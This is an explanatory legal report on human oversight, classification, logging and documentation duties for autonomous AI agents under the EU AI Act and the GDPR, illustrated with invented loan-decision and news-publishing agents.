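# Human oversight and verification of autonomous information systems under the EU AI Act

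## Which autonomous systems the Act covers, and from when

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages up to 2028, or up to 2030 for some older systems. The Act sorts AI systems by the risk they pose to health, safety and fundamental rights. It bans nine practices, including social scoring, according to the European Commission's public overview, *AI Act*. High-risk systems are legal but must meet detailed requirements. The Act imposes only disclosure duties on some other systems and leaves the rest largely unregulated.

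The requirements on human oversight, documentation, logging, accuracy and robustness apply to high-risk systems, so most of what the Act requires of a system depends on whether it is high-risk.

An autonomous information system is an AI system that gathers or processes information and then acts on it or publishes it with little human involvement. The Act has no such category, so it can classify two equally autonomous systems differently. Two invented examples, which recur in later sections, illustrate this. The "loan agent" gathers an applicant's records for a lender, assesses whether the applicant is creditworthy, and grants or refuses a consumer loan. The "news agent" collects reports on public affairs and publishes summaries that no editor has read. Both work alone from start to finish, but the loan agent is high-risk and the news agent normally is not.

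### Agents and the definition of an AI system

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system with some degree of autonomy that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The system may adapt after release, but it need not. The inference requirement excludes ordinary software. For example, the Commission says that an online questionnaire that matches voters to parties by fixed scoring would not be an AI system. By the same reasoning, a loan program that only applied a points table written by the bank's staff would probably fall outside the Act.

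AI agents are AI systems that plan and carry out several steps, usually by using other software. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer on its help desk for companies, explains why the Act covers them. The term is used loosely, but people broadly agree that an agent takes in input from its environment and carries out actions that may affect that environment. An agent typically contains a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can do many different tasks, such as the large language model behind a chatbot. It usually also has some form of interface, and a model with an interface counts as an AI system. The Act's existing definitions and rules therefore apply to agents, which are "not a separate category of AI".

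The European Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary, but a court seems unlikely to disagree that agents can be AI systems under the Act. The definition in Article 3(1) expressly allows for varying levels of autonomy and lists decisions among the outputs.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amended the Act and postponed its high-risk duties, added the phrase "Agentic AI" to the Act in July 2026. The phrase appears in Annex XIV, which lists codes for the kinds of system that a notified body (an independent organisation authorised to assess systems before release) is competent to examine, and it creates no duties for agents. Autonomy matters more in the separate rules for general-purpose models, where a model's autonomy and use of tools can lead the Commission to designate it as posing systemic risk. Designation places extra duties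 on the model's developer but does not make an agent built on the model high-risk.

### Who carries the duties

The Act divides its duties mainly between the provider and the deployer. The provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses a system under its own authority in a professional activity. If a software company sells the loan agent to a bank, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. If the bank builds the agent for its own use, it is both provider and deployer.

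A deployer can also become a provider unintentionally. Under Article 25(1), this happens when it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies such a system, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. With agents, a change of purpose is the most likely cause, because so many of them start out as general tools. For example, a bank that uses an all-purpose office assistant to judge loan applicants takes on the provider's duties for it. The original provider must then hand over technical documentation, describe known failure modes and give access for testing. The Omnibus spells out these obligations and keeps an exemption for an original provider that has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one.

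Providers can show that they meet the requirements by following harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the Commission's request to support a law. Once the EU's Official Journal publishes the reference to such a standard, the law presumes that a system following it meets the requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that its research service last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had so far published only one harmonised standard, on quality management.

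National market surveillance authorities are responsible for most enforcement. The Omnibus gave the AI Office, a part of the Commission, sole supervision of systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, with several exceptions. If the company that developed a large language model ran the news agent on that model, the AI Office would supervise the agent. One exception covers financial institutions, so national authorities would still supervise a bank that built the loan agent on its own model.

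### Two routes to high-risk status

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the product must be assessed by a third party before sale. The AI in a surgical robot is a typical case. The Omnibus narrowed this product route. Software that only assists users, adds convenience or improves efficiency does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Information systems will seldom be high-risk under this route, and neither the loan agent nor the news agent is.

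Article 6(2) instead classifies systems as high-risk by their purpose. Annex III names eight areas: biometrics; critical infrastructure; education; employment; essential private and public services; law enforcement; migration, asylum and border control; and justice and democratic processes. It lists specific uses within each area, and only those uses can make a system high-risk under Article 6(2). The Commission can amend the list under conditions set out in the Act.

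The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, explains how to read that list. *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission extended the consultation by a month to 23 July and planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. No final version appears to have come out by early December. The final guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means. But authorities will probably start from them, so a provider that departs from them would be wise to record its reasons.

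The loan agent falls under point 5(b) of Annex III, which covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score. The European Commission interprets creditworthiness as a person's ability and willingness to pay for what they have received. One of its examples is a system that scores people on their payment behaviour and income to support decisions on consumer credit. The loan agent does this scoring and also makes the credit decision.

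Point 5(b) does not cover several kinds of system similar to the loan agent, including those whose main purpose is to detect financial fraud, those that assess only companies, and those that value collateral. It also does not cover systems used only for loans that the Commission regards as non-essential, such as loans for leisure travel. A lender that wants to rely on this last exclusion has to show that its system handles only non-essential loans, because a system that handles both kinds is high-risk.

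The entry closest to the news agent is point 8(b), which covers systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote. Examples include a chatbot that a party uses to win support for its candidate and an AI tool that recommends parties to voters based on their views. The European Commission considers media outlets to be outside this entry in many cases, but perhaps not if a party runs them, if they have ties to a campaign, or if they offer voting advice. A system that tracks elected officials' proposals in parliament in order to inform people is also outside it.

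Point 8(b) classifies a system by its aim, and the Commission treats the system's actual effect after release as immaterial. A news agent that misstates a candidate's record in the week before a vote might sway more people than a party's chatbot, but only the chatbot would be high-risk. The news agent is still subject to the Act's disclosure rule for published text.

### The exceptions in Article 6(3)

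A system can have a use listed in Annex III and still avoid high-risk status. Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt such a system if it does no more than one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by grade level;
- improve the result of a human activity already completed, such as polishing a text that someone has drafted;
- detect patterns in past decisions or departures from them, such as oddities in a teacher's grading, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
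- prepare for an assessment, for example by indexing or searching files.

A system has to meet only one of the conditions, and the provider itself judges whether it does. The provider has to document that judgement before release and register the system in an EU database. Market surveillance authorities can review the judgement and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

These exceptions limit rules that protect fundamental rights, and the European Commission wants them read narrowly. Filing visa documents into fixed folders is a procedural task, but marking them as "useful" or "less useful" is not, because the label influences the person who decides. A system that supplies a caseworker with the relevant legal provisions does preparatory work, but one that recommends an outcome in the case does not. The exceptions are of little use for autonomous systems. Two of them,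 improving completed work and detecting patterns in past decisions, require that a person has already done the work, so a system that does the whole job itself cannot qualify under either.

A system that profiles people cannot qualify for any of the exceptions. The Act takes its definition of profiling from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Profiling is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their economic situation, reliability or behaviour. Sorting people by age or sex is not necessarily profiling, but drawing conclusions about them is. In one of the Commission's examples, a system checks whether hiring decisions depart from a firm's earlier pattern. That task could qualify for an exception, but the system does not qualify because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

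The loan agent has to profile applicants, because its function is to judge their finances and reliability from personal data. It therefore cannot qualify for the exception in Article 6(3), however its tasks are arranged. Profiling alone does not make a system high-risk. If the news agent chose stories for each reader based on their reading history, it might well be profiling them, but it would not need the exception because Annex III does not list its use.

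### Intended purpose, human involvement and linked agents

Classification under Annex III depends on a system's intended purpose. Article 3(12) defines this as the use that the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. Providers therefore have considerable influence over how their systems are classified, and the draft guidelines are partly meant to limit it. If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost any use and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising contradicts the exclusion.

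On the Commission's reading, a general-purpose agent sold "for any office task" is a high-risk system unless the provider clearly excludes high-risk uses, such as credit decisions and the ranking of job applicants, in all its materials. This reading is arguably broader than Article 3(12), which defines a system's intended purpose by the use the provider has specified, and a court might interpret the Act more narrowly.

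Human involvement has almost no effect on whether a system is classified as high-risk. The European Commission reasons that a person in the loop does not change the system's purpose. The loan agent would still be high-risk if a bank employee had to approve each of its refusals. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so a provider cannot cite that oversight as a reason for leaving the category. The human role can serve only as evidence for an Article 6(3) exception, by helping to show that the system's own task is procedural, preparatory or limited to improving finished work.

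Adding people does not lower a system's classification, so by the same logic removing them does not raise it, although the Commission does not dwell on this. For example, removing the last editor from a news service does not change its classification under Article 6. One can defend this on the ground that the Act regulates uses that threaten people's rights, whoever or whatever carries them out. But as a result, the Act's oversight rules apply to some systems that people already supervise closely and miss others that nobody supervises.

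On agents, the draft mostly addresses providers who might split up a system to escape the rules. Suppose the loan agent consists of four smaller agents: one fetches bank statements, one turns them into tables, one scores the applicant and one sends the decision. Taken alone, the agent that makes the tables performs a narrow procedural task. The European Commission would still treat all four as a single high-risk system, because their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. It expressly applies this to "agentic AI systems that coordinate and interact through linked actions" if those actions together serve a high-risk purpose. A component falls outside the high-risk system only if it is genuinely separable and its output does not materially influence the examination of the case.

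The draft is slightly inconsistent here, which the final text will need to resolve. A later paragraph denies the exceptions to any system that forms part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", without repeating the condition of a joint high-risk purpose. Read literally, a harmless document sorter would lose the exceptions merely because an agent calls on it. The earlier, narrower version fits the Act better, since Article 6(3) depends on whether a system materially influences a decision.

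### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for Annex I systems. The Omnibus moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

Sources disagree about when the legislators adopted Regulation 2026/1744. The European Parliament's research service gives 29 May 2026. The authoritative record, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026), gives 16 June for Parliament's position and 29 June for the Council's decision. The regulation is dated 8 July, the day it was signed. The Official Journal published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July.

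In the recitals, the European Parliament and Council say that late standards and delays in setting up national authorities and assessment bodies have made the burden on companies heavier than expected. The Commission had wanted to tie the start of the duties to its own confirmation that standards and other compliance tools were available. Parliament and the Council both rejected this and insisted on fixed dates, as the law firm Cuatrecasas recounts in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The duties will therefore begin on the dates below whether or not the standards are ready.

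| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy and the original prohibitions |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining rules, including disclosure duties |
| 2 December 2026 | New prohibitions on AI-made intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III systems, including the loan agent |
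| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for Annex I systems |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Under Article 111(2), as amended, the Act applies to a high-risk system released before the relevant start date only if its design changes significantly from that date on, though the prohibitions apply regardless. A bank that puts the loan agent into service in November 2027 could run it for years without meeting the high-risk requirements, while a competitor that launched the same design five weeks later would have to meet all of them. The draft guidelines still give 2 August 2026 as the cut-off because they predate the Omnibus. On Cuatrecasas's generous reading, a provider that has lawfully placed one unit of a given type and model on the market can go on selling more units of the same design, though the article itself is not worded that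 way.

Public authorities get only a temporary exemption. If a state student-loan scheme used the loan agent, the provider and the deployer would have to comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design never changed.

A private lender's loan agent keeps its exemption only until it undergoes a significant change. Article 111 does not define that term, though a recital to the Act treats it as equivalent in substance to "substantial modification". Developers often replace an agent's underlying model within months, and a new model can change how the agent weighs evidence even if the rest of the software stays the same. Such a replacement probably counts as significant at least sometimes. If it usually does, few loan agents will stay exempt for long, but neither the Omnibus nor the draft guidelines settle the question.

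## What the Act requires on human oversight

A provider that releases a loan agent on or after 2 December 2027 must comply with Article 14, the Act's main rule on human oversight. Human oversight means that people assigned to a system can understand, monitor, override and stop it while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an annotated copy of the amended text, shows that the Omnibus did not change the rule's wording. Article 14 does not cover the news agent, but its publisher must follow a disclosure rule in Article 50(4).

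### What the provider has to build

Article 14(1) requires the provider to design a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively during use. A warning in the manual is therefore not enough. If the loan agent showed bank staff only how many loans it had granted and refused each day, it would probably fail this requirement, because staff could not tell from those figures why it had refused someone.

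In a non-binding guide to Article 14, Spain's supervisory agency for AI, AESIA (2025), discusses a similar case, a system that assesses families' applications for public aid. AESIA wants officials to see, in plain language, how accurate the system's predictions have been, whether similar families received similar results, and the details of each decision. The system should also tell families why it refused their application and what would have to change for it to be accepted. A bank could reasonably ask the same of a loan agent.

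Under Article 14(2), oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in normal use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse. It matters most for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. For example, the loan agent might refuse creditworthy people from one group more often than those from others, even though it passed its tests before release.

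Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of its use. A provider therefore cannot use an agent's autonomy to justify lighter oversight. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. For the loan agent, the provider might build in a program that holds every refusal until a credit officer releases it, and might require the deployer to keep a rota of trained officers to check those refusals.

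In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems*, a Polish legal commentary, explains that under Recital 73 of the Act's explanatory preamble, high-risk systems should, where appropriate, have built-in constraints that they cannot override and that keep them responsive to human intervention. An instruction to the language model inside the loan agent would be a weak constraint, since the model might misread or ignore it. A separate program that controls access to the bank's payment system would be stronger.

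### The five abilities

Article 14(4) lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

| Point | Overseers must be able to | In the loan agent |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | An officer knows that the agent handles irregular income badly and notices a jump in refusals of self-employed people |
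| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | An officer knows that it is tempting to accept a confident recommendation |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | An officer knows whether a score of 0.7 is the probability of repayment or of default |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | An officer handles an application by hand, or turns a refusal into an approval |
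| (e) | Intervene in the system or stop it so that it halts in a safe state | An officer halts the agent without leaving loans half paid out |

Stopping an agent safely can be harder than stopping a system that only produces a score. Suppose again that the loan agent consists of four smaller agents. If an officer halts the one that scores applicants, the one that sends out decisions may keep working through its queue. A stop function has to reach all four and deal with contracts the bank has sent but not yet funded. AESIA advises having a way to deactivate the system immediately, whatever its level of autonomy, and mentions a continuity plan so that the work can go on.

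Point (b) is weaker than the others because it only requires the provider to enable overseers to remain *aware* of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. An officer could be fully aware of this tendency and still approve every recommendation within seconds.

AESIA proposes a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs to see whether people notice. In the public-aid example, the system proposes an amount that does not fit a family's income and needs, and the official has to mark it as wrong and give the correct range. AESIA would allow this mode only in test environments, because a planted error in live use could lead to a wrong decision in a real case. A bank could train its officers the same way, using invented applications in which the agent refuses a few sound borrowers.

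The Act does not require that particular test or specify how an authority should judge whether oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) compares checklists with empirical tests. A checklist is simple to apply but may miss the Act's broader goal of reducing risk. It is also hard to make exhaustive, since it could also cover the skills an overseer needs or the maximum length of an oversight shift. It is unclear, too, how often anyone should repeat the assessment. For the loan agent, a checklist can confirm that there is an override button, but a test is needed to find out whether officers press it when they should.

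### Whether a person must see each decision

Article 14 does not specify whether a person has to see each decision before it takes effect. For the loan agent, this is the most important omission. If a person does have to see each decision first, the agent can only make recommendations, and the bank needs enough staff to consider all of them.

The wording of Article 14 suggests that there is no general duty to approve every output before it takes effect. The article requires people to be able to oversee the *system*, and point (d) gives them the power to override an output "in any particular situation", not a duty to examine every output. The power to reverse an output also makes most sense if some outputs take effect first. Article 14(5) expressly requires people to verify biometric identifications before anyone acts on them, and the legislators would hardly have needed that paragraph if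 Article 14 already required prior approval for all outputs.

The main argument on the other side is proportionality. Under Article 14(3), a system with high risks and high autonomy needs strong measures, and for some systems only prior approval may be strong enough. Overseers can also use the powers in point (d) only if they learn of the decision in time. The EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, considers oversight during live operation potentially the most consequential kind, because the operator can still intervene before an output takes effect.

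For high-risk uses, AESIA's guide usually recommends a "human in the loop", who validates each action beforehand, even when there are many decisions. A "human on the loop", who supervises afterwards and can reverse what the system has done, is "not particularly recommended", because the harm to people's rights may be difficult to undo. The guide is not quite consistent, since its introduction describes intervention in every decision cycle as often neither possible nor desirable.

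AESIA wants a human in the loop in its public-aid example mainly because of the effect on the family, but also because the system only proposes an amount and nobody needs an instant answer. The loan agent decides rather than proposes, but most borrowers can wait a few hours, and a wrongful refusal may push someone towards a more expensive lender. AESIA would therefore probably want a credit officer to validate the loan agent's decisions too.

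A bank might compromise by letting the agent approve clear cases and holding every refusal for an officer to review. This would probably satisfy Article 14, but the bank would still need to review a sample of the approvals, because wrong ones leave people with debts they cannot pay. It would be riskier if the bank let the agent refuse people on its own and reviewed only a sample of refusals each month. This is defensible on the wording of Article 14, but it goes against AESIA's advice, and an authority could well find the oversight too weak for the risk.

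Prior approval carries a risk of automation bias because it turns the loan agent into a system that gives recommendations to people. Article 14(4)(b) emphasises this risk for such systems in particular. An officer who has to clear 300 refusals a day may add little to the agent's assessment.

The European Commission plans separate guidelines on how to comply with the high-risk requirements, and these could narrow the range of answers. Until then, providers should probably record why they chose a given level of oversight and any tests of whether it works.

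### Data protection law and automated loans

Lenders must comply with the GDPR as well as the AI Act, and the GDPR already restricts fully automated loan decisions. Its Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A recital gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

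Article 22(2) allows such decisions if they are necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the lender must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. SafeAIPro's *AI human oversight*, a compliance guide, infers from Article 22 that a person must review every such refusal. This overlooks the exceptions, which allow human review to take place after the decision and only at the applicant's request.

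In its *SCHUFA* judgment of 7 December 2023 (case C-634/21), the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that people will repay and passes the score to lenders. After a lender refused someone a loan, SCHUFA maintained that it had only supplied a score and that the lender had made the decision. If the Court had accepted this argument, both companies might have avoided responsibility under Article 22 for the automated part.

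The loan agent makes the whole decision, so Article 22 clearly applies and the bank needs one of the exceptions. The contract exception may be hard to use if staff at other lenders make these decisions, since full automation would then look convenient rather than necessary. Adding a person who routinely confirms the agent's refusals may not help either. The GDPR requires "meaningful" human involvement, as the researcher Cornelia Kutterer points out in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Kutterer suggests that companies look to the GDPR for guidance when they plan oversight under the Act.

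The GDPR protects individual applicants by letting them demand that a person review their case, while Article 14 of the AI Act concerns the people who supervise the system and applies even if no applicant complains. A bank that offered human review only on request might comply with the GDPR but not with Article 14, because its staff would see only the refusals that applicants contested.

### Two people for biometric identification

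Article 14(5) applies to remote biometric identification systems, such as cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If a stadium operator lawfully used such a system to spot banned visitors, a guard could not turn someone away because of a match that only one colleague had confirmed.

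The double-check rule does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers the check disproportionate. This is a large exception because it covers the police and border authorities, whose mistakes can lead to arrest or deportation. Without such a law, a police force has to carry out the double check like any other deployer.

Recital 73 limits the burden of this requirement. The two people who verify a result may belong to different organisations, one of them may be the system's operator, and it can be enough for the system to log their separate verifications automatically. The requirement does not cover a loan agent that compares an applicant's selfie with their identity card, because Annex III excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be.

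### What the deployer has to do

A provider can make oversight possible, but Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign it to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A bank clerk who can see an AI loan agent's refusals but needs a manager's permission to change them does not have the necessary authority. The Act does not limit how many decisions one person may oversee, so the bank has to work out how many cases an officer can properly consider.

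Article 26(1) requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions for use. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, a copy of the provision with a short summary, deployers are still free to organise their own staff and resources when they carry out the oversight measures the provider has indicated.

This gives the provider considerable influence over whether a person sees each decision. If the instructions for the loan agent require an officer to approve every refusal, the bank must arrange that, though it can choose which officers and in which office. In AESIA's somewhat different view, the deployer determines the level of autonomy and the provider supplies the technical means. The two views are compatible if the provider's instructions set a minimum and the bank can add to it. A bank that relaxed the provider's minimum would breach Article 26(1).

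Article 26(4) requires the deployer to ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. If the bank chooses which records the loan agent retrieves, it cannot blame the provider for decisions based on records that are years out of date.

Article 26(5) requires the deployer to monitor the system and, where relevant, report to the provider. If the deployer has reason to believe that the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. Suppose refusals of applicants with foreign birthplaces double after an update, and the bank can find no change in the applicants' finances to explain it. The bank would probably have to suspend the agent without waiting for proof of discrimination.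 If it has no staff left who can assess loans by hand, it would also have to stop lending.

The deployer must report serious incidents immediately, first to the provider and then to the importer or distributor and the authorities.

If a financial institution is subject to internal governance rules under EU financial services law, complying with those rules counts as fulfilling the "monitoring obligation" in the first subparagraph of Article 26(5). The scope of this provision is unclear, because the same subparagraph also contains the duties to suspend use and report incidents, and an institution might claim that those are covered too. The narrower reading, which covers only the duty to watch the system, seems better. That duty is what "monitoring" most naturally describes, and internal governance rules are a poor substitute for warning the provider of a fault that may affect other institutions.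 On either reading, the institution must still assign competent people to oversee the system under Article 26(2).

### The draft standard

Companies that want more specific instructions than Article 14 gives are waiting for prEN 18229-3, a draft European standard on human oversight. DIN, the German standards body, published the English draft on 7 August 2026 and invited comments until 7 October (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). StandICT.eu's listing of the draft, also titled *AI trustworthiness framework*, says it covers all sectors and is intended mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service.

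The table of contents that DIN released groups oversight measures into three categories. In the ordinary sense of the words, they would look like this in the loan agent:

- retrospective review: officers examine decisions after the agent has made them;
- alert-triggered intervention: the agent or another program flags a case, such as an applicant with contradictory records, and an officer steps in;
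- continuous monitoring: officers watch the agent's work as it happens.

The inclusion of retrospective review suggests that the drafters accept forms of oversight other than prior approval. This does not mean that retrospective review would be enough for a system that refuses people credit.

Several headings deal with the limits of human attention. One is "Reaction timeframe", the time a person has between noticing a problem and the harm it causes. A bank can lengthen that time by holding the loan agent's letters until the next morning. Another heading covers cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. A person cannot step in fast enough when software balances an electricity grid within milliseconds, for example, but a lender would struggle to claim the same about a consumer loan. A third heading covers overload and conflict.

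The draft has separate headings for awareness of automation bias and testing for it, but Article 14 covers only awareness. Other headings follow the Act closely. They are about functions to disregard, override and reverse an output and to bring the system to a safe state, and about the independence and competence of the people who review biometric matches.

Comments on the draft standard, prEN 18229-3, may not affect its first published version. CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European standards bodies, adopted an exceptional procedure for their delayed AI standards that lets them skip the formal vote if the enquiry on a draft succeeds. If they skip the vote, they will address the comments only in the next version. They do not appear to have announced a result for prEN 18229-3 by early December 2026. Even after publication, the standard will carry no presumption of conformity until it is cited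 in the Official Journal.

### Disclosure of AI-written news

The news agent can publish without human supervision as long as readers are told that its text is AI-generated. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) has required deployers to disclose that AI generated or manipulated a text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. The rule does not apply if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it, or if the law authorises the use for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crime.

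The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, interpret the labelling requirement broadly. Matters of public interest include politics, public services, justice, health, the environment, consumer safety and any economic, scientific or cultural development that may be a subject of public debate. Even an AI-written summary of a journalist's own article about a town council decision needs a label unless someone has reviewed it. Text behind a paywall still counts as published.

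A text that only one person can see is not published in this sense. The European Commission gives the example of a chatbot's news summary that only the user who asked for it can see. If the news agent wrote a separate briefing for each subscriber on request, its publisher could probably avoid Article 50(4), even if it had a million subscribers and the briefings were nearly identical. Other parts of Article 50 would still require the provider to mark the text in machine-readable form and, if readers interact with the agent directly, to make sure they know it is an AI system.

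The label must be clear to readers without special tools and present when they first see the text. A line in the terms of use is not enough. The duty falls on the media company that runs the news agent. Individual journalists who work for the company are not separate deployers, and a platform that merely hosts the articles is not a deployer either.

To publish the text without a label, the company needs an editor who actually judges its substance. The European Commission defines human review as a deliberate examination of the text's substance by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement, who must at least check the facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor actually uses the power to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds. A spelling check, a quick approval or simply having an editorial policy does not qualify.

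Automated review does not qualify either. In one of the Commission's examples, AI-written articles still need a label when a second AI system reviews and edits them and a human editor then checks only the grammar. The exception depends on who did the reviewing, so the label is required even if the second system catches more factual errors than an editor would. A publisher could still use an automated checker to help its editor find mistakes.

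The company must also accept ultimate legal responsibility for publication and make it easy to find out who holds editorial responsibility and how to contact them. If the news agent rewrites an article to add the latest figures after an editor has approved it, the exception no longer applies, and the article needs a label or another review. Stories that a news agent updates every few minutes will therefore almost always need a label.

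A person therefore has to examine each unlabelled article before publication, which is more than Article 14 expressly requires for a loan refusal. The publisher can avoid this review by labelling the article, and Article 50(4) does not require a labelled article to be accurate. The bank cannot avoid oversight through disclosure, because telling applicants that a machine refused them would not satisfy Article 14.

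## Documentation, logs and the assessment of compliance

An authority checking whether the loan agent meets Article 14 has to rely largely on records. These include general documentation of the system, such as the provider's account of how it was tested, and logs of what the system did in particular cases. The provider itself assesses whether the loan agent complies before releasing it, so outsiders may not read any of these records until something has gone wrong. The news agent is not high-risk, so the record-keeping duties below do not apply to it.

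### The technical documentation

Article 11 requires the provider of a high-risk system to draw up technical documentation before release and to keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the minimum contents, which include the system's intended purpose, its versions, the other software it interacts with, the main design choices and the assumptions behind them, the risk management system, and the plan for monitoring the system after release.

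Point 2(e) of the annex requires the provider to assess which human oversight measures the system needs under Article 14, including technical measures that help deployers interpret its output. An assessment requires more than a list of features. If the loan agent approves loans alone but holds refusals for an officer to review, the file should explain why that division suits the risk and what the officer has to see to judge a refusal.

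Point 2(g) requires the provider to record its test procedures, the main characteristics of the test data, and the metrics it used for accuracy, robustness and possible discrimination. The file must also contain the test logs and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. On the natural reading of "all", a provider whose agent failed a bias test in March and passed it in May must keep both reports.

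The same point requires metrics for compliance with the other requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight. So a provider arguably has to state how it measured whether oversight works, even though Article 14 prescribes no test. For example, a report on how many planted errors credit officers caught would be better evidence than a screenshot of the override button.

An agent usually runs on another company's model and uses other companies' tools, so those companies often hold part of the information. Article 25(4), as reworded by the Digital Omnibus, requires the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt unless they supply a general-purpose model. The loan agent's provider could use such an agreement to require the supplier to give notice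 before changing the language model.

Small and medium-sized companies, and now also somewhat larger "small mid-caps", may supply the Annex IV information on a simplified form that the Commission must produce.

Article 17 also requires a quality management system, with written procedures for design, testing, data, changes to the system, incident reports and accountability within the company. A bank that builds its own loan agent can largely rely on the internal governance rules it already follows under financial services law, but it still needs the Act's procedures for risk management, monitoring after release and reporting serious incidents.

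Under Article 18, the provider must keep the technical documentation, the quality management documents and its declaration of conformity for ten years after release.

### Instructions for use and automatic logs

A deployer receives the instructions for use, but not normally the technical documentation. Article 13 requires the instructions to be concise, complete, correct and clear. They must state the accuracy the deployer can expect, the known circumstances that could reduce it or create risks, the oversight measures and any changes the provider has planned in advance. Where relevant, they must also explain how to collect, store and interpret the logs. If the provider knew that the loan agent misjudges irregular incomes and left this out of the instructions, the bank could not train its officers to look for this error.

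The European Commission's *Article 12* states that a high-risk system must technically allow the automatic recording of events (logs) over its lifetime. According to Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 6 — 49)*, a copy of the Act's high-risk rules, these logs must help to identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, support the provider's monitoring after release, and let the deployer monitor the system in operation.

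Explaining an individual decision is not on that list. Article 12 also prescribes specific log entries only for remote biometric identification, where the log must show, among other things, the period of each use and the people who verified a match. The loan agent falls under the general standard, which requires a level of traceability appropriate to the system's intended purpose. A provider would have a weak case for logging only daily totals and error reports, since the agent's purpose is to decide individual cases and nobody could investigate a suspicious refusal from daily totals.

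Articles 19 and 26(6) require the provider and the deployer to keep the logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose. The minimum is six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep the logs as part of the records that financial services law requires, and may have to keep them longer.

Six months is a short time to keep the logs of a loan decision. An applicant who complains after nine months might find that the system's documentation, which is kept for ten years, still exists but the log of their own case has been deleted. The bank cannot keep the logs indefinitely, because they contain personal data and the GDPR limits how long it may store them. The time applicants have to bring a legal claim would be a sensible starting point for setting the retention period.

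The words "under their control" leave a gap. If only the supplier of the language model has a record of the model's intermediate steps, these two articles may not require either the provider or the bank to keep it. The provider would then have to secure that record by contract.

### The impact assessment and the right to an explanation

Some deployers must also write an assessment of their own. Article 27 requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of systems that assess creditworthiness or set the price of life and health insurance. The bank is therefore covered. Before it first uses the loan agent, it has to describe:

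- the process in which it will use the agent, and for how long and how often;
- the groups of people likely to be affected and the specific harms they risk;
- how it will carry out human oversight;
- what it will do if the harms occur, including how it will handle complaints.

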